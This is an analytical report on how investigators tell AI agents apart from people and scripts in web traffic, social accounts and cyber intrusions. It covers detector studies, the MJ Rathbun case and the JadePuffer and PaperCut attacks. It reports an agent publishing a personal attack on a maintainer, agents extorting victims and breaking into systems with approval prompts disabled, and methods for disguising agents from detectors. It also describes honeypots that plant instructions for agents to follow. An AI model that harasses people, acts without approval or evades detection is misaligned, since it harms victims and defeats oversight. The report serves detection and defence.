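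The headers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT included "HeadlessChrome", the name of a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window and that hardly anyone uses for ordinary browsing. In 89 per cent of Browser Use's requests, the headers were inconsistent with one another in ways that a normal browser's would not be. Both signs point to automation on any website, but neither shows that a language model was in control.

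The perfect score for behaviour is also partly due to the test pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, and one of the features recorded which pages a visitor had opened, a clue that isn't available on an ordinary website. The sample was also so small that, even with no errors on 30 people, the true rate of false alarms could be close to 10 per cent. On a site with 10,000 human visitors a day, up to 1,000 of them would be falsely accused.

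Behavioural fingerprints can differ between versions of the same product. Wang tested a Claude browser extension that usually filled in fields without keystrokes. Kang and colleagues tested a version that works from screenshots, which typed each character. An investigator who compares a session with a published description of "Claude" needs to know which version the description covers.

The connection is most useful early in a visit, before there is much behaviour to measure. After three requests, the combined test had an F1 of just over 0.6. That may be enough to choose which visitors to watch, but it is too low to decide which to block.

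### Two classes or three

Many bot detectors classify each visitor as a human or a bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tried four such detectors on AI agents. They trained each detector on 5,000 sessions by people and bots, then tested it on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a popular browser automation tool.

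| Two-class detector | Agents passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for data in tables | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.0% |

Choudhary and colleagues then added a third class and included agent sessions in the training data. Three types of detector, each trained ten times, identified every agent in the test.

The researchers conclude that a two-class detector cannot handle three kinds of visitor, but a two-class XGBoost detector caught every agent. They call this a coincidence because XGBoost relied on missing scroll and mouse events, yet their three-class detectors rely on much the same missing events. The improvement probably came from training on agents rather than from adding a third class, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a two-class detector would also catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots.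 A third class is still useful to a site that wants to block bots but admit agents.

Mouse-movement events per second and variation in click duration were together enough to find every agent without mistaking any person or bot for one. One measurement used alone also caught every agent, but only because the detector labelled every visitor an agent. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor that reports only how many agents its product catches.

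The detectors tested by Choudhary and colleagues recognised how Playwright operates a browser, not how a language model thinks. They didn't need measures of pauses, which the researchers had expected to distinguish agents because a model needs time to decide what to do next. The study also used simulated bots instead of recorded ones, so nobody knows how the detectors would classify an ordinary Playwright script with no AI in it, though they might well classify it as an agent.

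The human sessions are another weakness. They came from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs without typing or scrolling, while Claude filled in forms, logged in and read pages. The detectors still found every agent after the researchers removed the features that depended on the task. But the human and agent sessions also came from different recording systems, which could affect measures such as mouse events per second.

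Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether more human-like mouse movement would fool the detectors. The agent first used curved mouse paths and random pauses, then paths from a neural network trained on human movements, then the same paths with added jitter and more realistic timing. In the last test, it replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. The detectors caught all 1,274 disguised sessions. The researchers report 22,990 predictions with no misses, but that figure includes undisguised sessions and counts each session ten times, once for each round of training. The disguised sessions alone suggest a miss rate below about 0.3 per cent for this agent and these disguises.

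All the disguised agents still operated the browser through Playwright, and Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents controlling it another way would probably escape detection. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) later found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent remained detectable when only its browser properties or only its behaviour was altered. An agent with both altered passed every check they tried, although the timing between its actions may still give it away.

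### Which model is driving

These tests identify the agent or the automation tool, not the model inside it. To identify the model, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 models through the same harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. The models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, and the researchers used a classifier to identify each model from its actions and their timing. F1 scores ranged from 0.45, for one model on a shopping task, to 0.96, for another model on one set of Wikipedia questions. Even the lowest score is far better than guessing among 14 models.

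When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses restored macro F1 to 0.74–0.81. The classifier therefore learns how a model behaves in a particular harness, and an investigator who doesn't know which harness was used can't rely on the classifier's results.

Recognizing an unknown model is even harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, detection was worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks. On those three, its sessions tended to look more familiar to the classifier than sessions from the models it was trained on.

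### People who look automated

The strongest signs of an agent in these studies were no mouse movement, text that appears all at once, and a page that jumps instead of scrolling. Many people produce the same signs. A password manager fills in a login form without a keystroke. Blind people who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, usually navigate with the keyboard and may never touch a mouse. Dictation software can insert whole phrases at once, and a touch screen records no pointer movement between taps. Someone who fills in the same form all day may paste every answer.

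None of the three studies reports an error rate for people who use assistive software. Wang's participants were all undergraduates, Kang and colleagues' participants all used the same laptop, and the people in Choudhary and colleagues' data were solving puzzles with a mouse. A detector could score perfectly on all three groups and still block many disabled users. Before acting on a detector's results, a site could ask people who use assistive software to test it, and count how many it flags. Until someone has done that, a flag is better used to trigger a second check that these users can complete than to refuse service.

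### False names in both directions

The browser's name in the headers is plain text, like a co-author line in a commit message, so any program can use any name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a bot that used an agent's name and an agent that used the name of an ordinary browser. The data came from Cequence, which sells bot management and tools for controlling agents, so it has an interest in showing that names and simple bot scores can't be trusted. Outsiders can't check its traffic data.

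During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. The traffic was credential stuffing, in which attackers try large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords. It was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent traffic that Cequence counted across five industries that week. A site that relied on the names visitors gave would have let the attack through and greatly overestimated its agent traffic.

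The pattern of visits is strong evidence of an attack, because real customers' agents would sometimes log in successfully or look at a product. It doesn't show whether the attackers used an AI agent or a simple script, which is all that credential stuffing needs.

In the other case, new automated traffic began reaching a large telecom company the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

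When a new browser version came out, the company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost nothing to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours. That suggests that one organisation was managing all the browsers. It doesn't prove that an AI was using them, since a company that manages its employees' computers could update them just as quickly. The launch date and the customers' chores make a personal agent the most likely explanation. This kind of evidence requires a large group of sessions, because a single visitor with an up-to-date browser is not suspicious.

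After Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the telecom company's transactions as automated but not malicious, the company let the traffic continue under monitoring. For many sites, what a visitor does matters more than whether it is an agent. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven involved bookings, purchases, sign-ins or account management. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for steps such as payments and account changes, which would also spare most human visitors who look automated from those checks.

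Impersonators pose as other AI bots as well as consumer agents. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single actor that posed as 32 AI bots while hunting for login credentials. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that the names included OpenAI and Claude crawlers, and that the actor was also looking for private keys and cloud configuration files. Some AI companies publish the IP addresses their bots use, so a site can compare a visitor's address with the list. This check doesn't work for an agent on a customer's own computer, because the agent connects from the customer's address.

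## Testing who runs an online account

A platform can examine an account's logins, and sometimes its typing and mouse movements. Everyone else can see only the public profile, the posts and the times they appeared. That is often enough to show that software did the posting. It is much harder to establish whether a person told the software what to post. The best-known attempt to measure this, on a social network for agents, has serious flaws.

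### Six signs of an agent

Outsiders can look for six signs in the public record, all of which have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it suggests an agent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity day and night with no long break | People have to sleep | Several people share the account, or the owner schedules posts in advance |
| Evenly spaced posts | Many agents run on a timer | The owner posts at the same time every morning |
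| Long replies within seconds | Nobody types that fast | The owner pasted a prepared answer |
| Wording typical of chatbots | A model may have written it | The owner had a chatbot translate or polish their own text, or just writes that way |
| Several accounts acting within seconds of one another | One script may run them all | Colleagues or fans responded to the same alert |
| A leftover refusal or an unfilled template | The text went out without anyone reading it | The owner was quoting a chatbot or joking |

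A slip, such as posting a chatbot's refusal message, is the most specific of these signs. Researchers compiled Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter bots from 2023, by searching for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. But this kind of search finds only careless operators, since a simple filter can remove the phrase before a post goes out.

### The MJ Rathbun case

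In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) considered the pull request clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile. These suggested that the account was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running with access to the accounts its operator provides. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human to take part in new code contributions. The account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name.

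In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought it self-evident that an AI had written and uploaded the attack, but couldn't tell whether a person had told it to. Shambaugh asked readers for statistics on the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann showed how to extract them from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours after this activity began. Shambaugh called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

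Activity lasting 59 hours is good evidence that no single person was doing the work by hand, because hardly anyone can stay at a keyboard that long. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack. Someone who started the agent on Tuesday evening could easily have been awake eight hours later and ordered the post with one sentence. GitHub has no record of an operator's messages to an agent, so a spontaneous attack and one that the operator ordered would look the same there. After *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to the story, a reader named Daniel Feenberg made a similar objection, that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

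Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but this didn't help. Much of the activity consisted of replies, so the plot probably showed when American users were awake. Any agent that mostly replies to people can seem to sleep at night because those people are asleep.

The agent gave a confused account of its instructions. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but only after the attack. The same comment implied that the agent had deployed itself and given itself this advice. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight, which seems right, because a language model can produce a plausible history of itself without any record of what happened.

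Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes template sentences connected with an AI agent's blogging, such as "Today I learned about [topic] and how it applies to [context]." Gizmodo took them as a sign that the agent had instructions to present every bug fix as a discovery. If a person wrote the templates, they shaped the blog even if they didn't order any particular post.

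### How the operator became known

No one identified the operator from the activity record. Shambaugh had publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they ran it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. About six days after the attack, someone published a statement on the agent's blog. They described an OpenClaw agent that ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no company saw everything it did. They wrote that they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that they usually sent the agent only five to ten words at a time, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

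They also published the agent's "soul" document, a text file that sets its personality and that the agent can edit. The document described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Publishing on the blog showed that the writer had some control over the agent's accounts, but not that the statement was true.

Shambaugh compared the statement with the agent's posts. The agent wrote in a chatbot style, with many dashes, lists and headings, while the statement was rambling and had spelling mistakes. The statement also had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor. A person therefore probably wrote the statement, though anyone could produce the same differences by asking a model for a rambling text with typos and passing it through Word.

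Shambaugh then gave odds for three explanations of the attack:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without instructions | 75% | It later apologised and attacked nobody else | The operator is anonymous, and their denial is impossible to check |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | They could send messages throughout, and stayed silent for six days | The agent and the operator both wrote that guidance came only afterwards |
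| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | The research and long posts came too fast for manual work |

These figures are one person's judgement, and some are better supported than others. The speed and the 59 hours make a human impostor unlikely, but they do little to distinguish an agent acting alone from one following orders, since both could research and write quickly. Much of the evidence on that question comes from the operator and the agent, and neither is an independent source. Even if the agent did act alone, Shambaugh couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines in the soul document.

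The evidence that might have settled the matter is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The companies whose models the agent used may still have parts of the exchange. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

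### Posting intervals on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is a study of Moltbook, a discussion site for agents only that opened in late January 2026. Li set out to separate agents that posted by themselves from agents whose owners prompted them to post. Shambaugh cited the study in support of the idea of a human impostor, as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, but it doesn't show that.

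The method depends on how OpenClaw works. It wakes each agent on a timer, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at even intervals, while a person's prompts would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps between posts of 3.8, 4, 4 and 4.2 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.14, so its CoV is about 0.04. If the gaps are 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 12 hours, the average is still 4, but the standard deviation is 4.7 and the CoV is about 1.2. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and required at least five posts.

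The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, from 55,932 accounts:

| Class | Accounts | Share of accounts with five or more posts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Undecided | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 54 per cent is a share of the more active accounts, not of activity, and the rule leaves 88 per cent of all accounts unclassified. "Human-influenced" also covers agents whose owners sometimes told them to post, which is very different from a person posing as a bot.

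Li had no accounts of known status to test the rule on, so he or she looked for indirect support. Neither promotional language nor the type of Twitter account that owned the agent was related to the timing classes. Li concludes that these signals measure different aspects of human influence, but the same results would appear if the timing rule didn't measure human influence at all.

The main check used a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as proof that human-run accounts came back first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high autonomous rate in the days after the restart to timer-driven agents resuming before human operators did. These explanations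 conflict, and in either case a person had to reconnect every agent.

The shutdown may have created the irregularity it was meant to test. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with 48 hours in between. Its CoV is about 1.6, so the rule would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap from the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, accounts that were active before the shutdown and returned promptly would tend to look irregular, whoever ran them.

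The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, so a typical one was probably not following the four-hour cycle that justifies the rule. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

*Form Without Function* (2026) provides direct evidence against treating irregular timing as a sign of a human. It computed the same ratio for 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and classed 99 of them as irregular. Many had a median gap between actions of under a minute, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Very short gaps are better evidence of software than even spacing is, although a person may still have written the script and chosen when to run it.

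Li's most widely relevant conclusion is that people were behind Moltbook's viral posts, in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded a religion. One argument is that none of six viral themes began with an autonomous account. However, Li could compute the timing of only four of the six accounts that started them. Li counted 15.3 per cent of classified accounts as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. The conclusion may still be right, particularly since a security flaw let people post directly as any agent, but this argument gives it little support.

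Timing was more useful for linking accounts. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on one day. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would rarely comment so close together on so many posts, so the four almost certainly shared a script or a trigger. Li attributes them to a single operator, but found their comments unusually varied in content and acknowledges that there may have been several operators. Coordinated people can produce similar bursts on ordinary social networks, and *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) lists both automated scheduling and organised human trolling as causes.

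### Whether other users notice

Unlike users of Moltbook, users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView expect to meet people rather than agents. They post opinions and invite others to change them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each reply, the system generated 16 candidates with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used another model to pick the best. It then posted that reply after a random delay, which removed reply speed as a clue.

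The accounts also invented life stories, so a detailed life story is no evidence that an account belongs to a person. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* mentions accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some kind of personal identity.

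The researchers, not the forum's users, revealed the experiment. They told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts had posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to a comment that has changed their view.

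AI accounts can take part in a busy forum for months without being publicly exposed. But the experiment didn't measure how many people noticed, because nobody asked them, and some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Reddit's automated spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without notice. The filters may have been responding to new accounts or unusual activity, and without knowing how many human accounts they hid in the same period, one can't treat 21 out of 34 as the success rate of an AI test.

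Controlled experiments give a better measure of what people notice. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI teammates into live text chats with 786 people. Across 1,572 judgements, participants did no better than chance at telling AI from human teammates. They relied on reply speed, fluency and whether the messages seemed scripted, all of which were only weakly related to who was writing. A computer could classify the same conversations very accurately, so the chats contained better clues than the ones people used. In another experiment with group chats, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people's identifications had a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658.

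### Detectors for model-run accounts

Some detectors reportedly make very few errors. One is *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses an account's profile, activity and posts. It writes the activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string. A repetitive history such as OROROROR shrinks more than a varied one. TRACE-Bot also scores the posts with Fast-DetectGPT and a similar tool, and combines all the evidence with a neural network.

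| Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | People flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox8-23 | 98.5% | 0.983 | 0.987 | 4 of 228 |
| BotSim-24 | 97.5% | 0.957 | 0.995 | 9 of 200 |

The false-alarm rates in the last column, 1.8 and 4.5 per cent, follow from the published scores and the sizes of the test sets.

Both tests were easy in the same way as many tests of code detectors. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on random samples of the same collection, which *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* says inflates scores. In Fox8-23, the bots date from 2023 but the human accounts come from older collections, the latest from 2019. Since the profile data includes each account's opening date, the detector could have learned to tell the collections apart. BotSim-24 comes from a simulation.

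Wang and colleagues' own tests strengthen this suspicion. With only the profile, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on Fox8-23, the same as for the full system, and 99 per cent on BotSim-24, higher than for the full system. Adding posts and activity therefore did not improve accuracy. With only activity, accuracy was 88 per cent on Fox8-23 but 55 per cent on BotSim-24. An investigator looking at a new account should expect much lower accuracy than the full system's reported figures.

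*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day experiment that tested detectors on bots from outside the detectors' training data. The experiment took place on a private social network with 80 bots and 225 human accounts. The bots learned by trial and error when to post, follow or stay quiet to avoid a detector. The paper doesn't show that language models ran the bots, so its results are only indirect evidence about agents.

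Existing detectors did about as well as guessing, with accuracy between 38.5 and 55.8 per cent in a comparison where roughly half the accounts were bots. After retraining on accounts from the experiment, the best single detector's F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. A platform would need confirmed examples of a new campaign's bots before it could retrain a detector this way.

Participants could also report suspected bots. When La Gatta and colleagues combined the reports and gave more weight to accurate reporters, precision was 0.672 and recall 0.513. These figures are optimistic because the weights came from the participants' results in the same experiment. The number of reports alone also helped to identify bots, which made up 47 per cent of the accounts with one report, 63 per cent of those with two and 86 per cent of the seven accounts with four. Several reports are a reason to examine an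 account first, but an account with none may still be a bot, since participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

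## Reading the traces of an intrusion

Criminals automated much of their work long before language models existed, so evidence that software carried out a break-in doesn't show that an agent did. The break-in could also have been carried out by a fixed script, which runs the same steps on every machine, or by a person who asked a model for help. Responders, the specialists who investigate intrusions, look for clues in the commands, logs and files on the victim's machines. Occasionally they find a server that the attackers forgot to secure.

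Security companies described many attacks by agents in 2026. They often have strong evidence that a model took part, but usually much weaker evidence that nobody was directing it. These companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make the attacks sound new and autonomous. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, presents findings on autonomous attacks alongside the company's own AI defence product.

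### Signs in the code and commands

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of an intrusion. The security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to an attacker who broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. From there the attacker reached a second company server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, pieces of code the attacker sent through the Langflow server. Clark concludes that a language model ran the extortion from start to finish.

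The JadePuffer payloads were full of comments explaining each step and why some databases were worth deleting first. Clark argues that models annotate throwaway commands this way by default and people don't. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show who ran it. A person can paste a chatbot's script into a terminal, and a script that a model wrote earlier keeps its comments whenever it is reused. Comments about the particular victim are more informative, because a script written in advance is unlikely to contain them. One payload contained a comment that a certain database was the largest and should be deleted too.

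Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, calls such comments, along with reasoning text and unusual sequences of commands, increasingly "reliable signals" of an autonomous agent. Neither Trent nor Clark gives error rates. Caution is warranted because detectors in the benchmarks for AI-written code often mistook people's explanatory comments for a model's.

Speed is the sign that gets the most attention. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, attackers planted a web shell, a hidden file that lets them run commands on a web server, then handed control to an agent. One agent ran about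 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or at least one every 10.5 seconds on average. While a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds.

When an agent takes over from a person during an intrusion, comparing the two is fairer than comparing unrelated attacks because the victim is the same. But the comparison is valid only if the investigators used something other than speed to decide when the agent took over. A person could also make up the difference between 10 and 24 seconds by pasting prepared commands. Another campaign had more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, an average of only about one every two minutes, including idle hours.

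Extreme speed may be evidence against an agent. A model usually needs a few seconds to read a result and write the next command, while an ordinary program can send hundreds of requests in that time. A steady run of closely spaced commands, each depending on the result of the last, is better evidence of an agent.

The total length of an attack is even weaker evidence of whether an agent carried it out. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used agents to breach a company's network. Unit 42 puts the time at under ten hours and counts more than 50 methods from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The agents also took over the victim's AI services for later stages of the attack. A skilled team with good tools might also use many methods in ten hours, so neither number is enough to identify an agent without a record of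 how the attacker chose each step.

### How the attacker reacts to errors

A failed step is more useful to an investigator than a successful one, because it shows whether the attacker understood what went wrong. JadePuffer's attempt to create an administrator account left this record:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The attacker creates the account, but a coding error probably leaves its stored password blank |
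| 19:34:36 | The login fails |
| 19:34:48 | The attacker tries a default login and generates a new password at the same time |
| 19:35:07 | The attacker deletes the account and creates it again, using a different method to prepare the password |
| 19:35:18 | The login succeeds |

The attacker went from the failed login to a 15-line correction in 31 seconds. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find its cause and write the fix. This is convincing for someone working alone, but a person supervising a coding agent could have approved each step in that time.

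A fixed script can also contain fallbacks for problems its author foresaw, but JadePuffer made several corrections of different kinds. When a server replied in an unexpected format, the next payload could read that format. When a database rule blocked a deletion, the next payload switched the rule off and then on again. A script's author would have had to anticipate every one of these problems, so the corrections together are much stronger evidence of a model than any single one.

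Models also generate false information. According to one of JadePuffer's comments, the attacker had already copied the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, and a model could have reproduced it from its training data.

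Human criminals also bluff about stolen data and make mistakes with encryption. The Bitcoin address belongs to a real wallet with 737 transactions. Clark acknowledges that the operator might have supplied it, but still counts it among "four independent lines of evidence" for a model. It is better left out, which leaves the comments, the corrections and the response to planted text.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports a more sceptical reading by Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. He points out that a person still directs the model, and he takes the missing decryption key as a sign of an unskilled operator. The two readings are compatible, since an unskilled person could start an agent and never check its work.

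### Files from the attackers' own servers

The best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. Attackers often store tools and stolen data on a rented server, and some leave its folders open to anyone who finds the address. If they used an agent, the folders may contain its settings, its notes or a transcript of the whole session.

CloudSEK, a security company, found a server with session transcripts from several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The operator had switched off every request for approval and sent the agents tasks through Telegram. The transcripts also contained prompts that a person had typed, including a reusable one that falsely described the attacks as authorised security tests. This evidence shows that the agents worked without approval for each step and that a person gave them their tasks, both of which are hard to establish from a victim's logs.

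Other finds are less complete. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, published by the security company Hunt.io, describes open folders that contained records of an agent partway through mapping the ministry's network in July 2026. VMRay recovered part of a Russian-speaking group's control panel, which labels each entry in the group's knowledge base as written by a person or posted by an agent.

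Missing records are harder to interpret, because an empty log can mean that nobody used the agent or that someone didn't want a record. Unit 42 investigated an operator who used Telegram to direct an agent running a DeepSeek model. The agent found targets and started attacks without further help. The operator had also tried other tools, and according to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the logs contained ten interactions with Claude Code, mostly connection tests. Investigators couldn't confirm that the operator had used Codex, because its conversation log was switched off.

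The operators in all these cases were careless with their own servers. Investigators have far less evidence about more careful operators, who may direct their agents differently.

### Two accounts of the PaperCut campaign

In the PaperCut campaign, files from the attacker's server change how to interpret the speed recorded on the victims' side. Starting on 31 August 2026, an attacker exploited two newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, which organisations use to manage printing, to break into at least 440 installations. GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a worldwide network of decoy sensors, describes "hundreds of AI Agents" that used OpenAI's Codex as their harness and ran a DeepSeek model. At the start of the main campaign, the attacker gained access to 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

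Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examined files from the same server and found that an ordinary program accounted for much of this speed. The program could process up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. The model seems to have contributed by building the program, working out why it failed on particular machines and changing the code. Eleven break-ins in 26 seconds are therefore poor evidence that 11 agents were each making decisions, although an agent probably helped write the software that made the break-ins possible.

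The most revealing files were notes that the coding agent apparently kept so a later session could continue the work. They listed finished tasks, obstacles and next steps. One mentioned material "requested by user", and another recorded that a long scan had been "interrupted by user". GreyNoise's timeline also shows that the attacker received a request for permission to continue about 80 minutes after the work began. A person was evidently following at least part of the work.

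Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". It found no evidence that a model had discovered the flaws, chosen hundreds of targets and broken into them on its own. GreyNoise emphasizes the agents more, but it also describes them as directed by the attacker in the subtitle of its timeline.

The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet 20 of the 440 victims in GreyNoise's table were in those countries. GreyNoise presents this as agents departing from their instructions, but acknowledges that it doesn't know why it happened. An error in the database that matched addresses to countries would have had the same effect, as would a script that skipped the filter. Blackpoint Cyber found that the exclusions changed during the campaign, which makes a simple mistake in handling the lists more plausible.

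### Decoys that test for a reader

Most signs depend on what the attacker happens to do, but an investigator can set a test with a honeypot, a decoy computer with no legitimate users. Anyone who tries to break in is either attacking it or scanning for weaknesses. Defenders have long used honeypots to collect attackers' tools, and they can adapt honeypots to detect agents by planting text that a language model would read and act on.

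Suppose a decoy displays a message after login that tells the visitor to run a harmless, made-up command before continuing. A fixed script ignores the message because its author didn't know about it. A person might notice it, but would need time to read it and would probably be suspicious. An agent receives the message as part of its input and may run the command within a couple of seconds. The defender therefore checks whether the visitor ran the command and how quickly.

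Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, built a system of this kind by adding planted instructions and timing measurements to a decoy server (Reworr and Volkov, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). In about three months, the system recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. The true rate could be higher or lower, because an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have gone uncounted, and the eight were only candidates.

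JadePuffer provides newer evidence. Clark reports that the model read text planted on the target and did something that made sense only if it had understood it. The model responded to planted text this way in sessions weeks apart. Clark also mentions a "jail" that captured the attacker's files, so the Langflow server was probably a decoy. Repeated responses are much better evidence than one, but Clark doesn't reveal the text or the action, so outsiders can't judge how likely a person was to do the same.

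A response to planted text shows that something read it, and a very fast response makes an unaided person unlikely. But a model that responds may not be working alone, because a person could have copied the server's output, including the planted text, into a chatbot and then run whatever it suggested. The lack of a response is weaker evidence, because developers try to train agents to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and an agent may recognise the trap.

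### Which signs count for most

No published error rates support a precise ranking, but the cases suggest this order, with the most useful sign first:

| Sign | Agent or fixed script? | Agent or person using AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts with the operator's prompts | Strong | Strong |
| Agent's settings or notes | Strong if they match the attack | Moderate |
| Fast response to planted text | Strong | Moderate |
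| Many specific corrections within seconds | Strong | Moderate |
| Comments in recovered code | Moderate if about this victim, otherwise weak | Weak |
| Invented claims and pointless steps | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Speed and parallel activity alone | Weak | Weak to moderate |

The last column is weaker because an agent and a person using AI may depend on the same model, so they can produce identical code and make the same mistakes. They differ in how often a person intervenes, which the victim's machines don't record. Long runs of quick, varied decisions make close supervision less likely, but someone may still have sent a short message that changed the goal.

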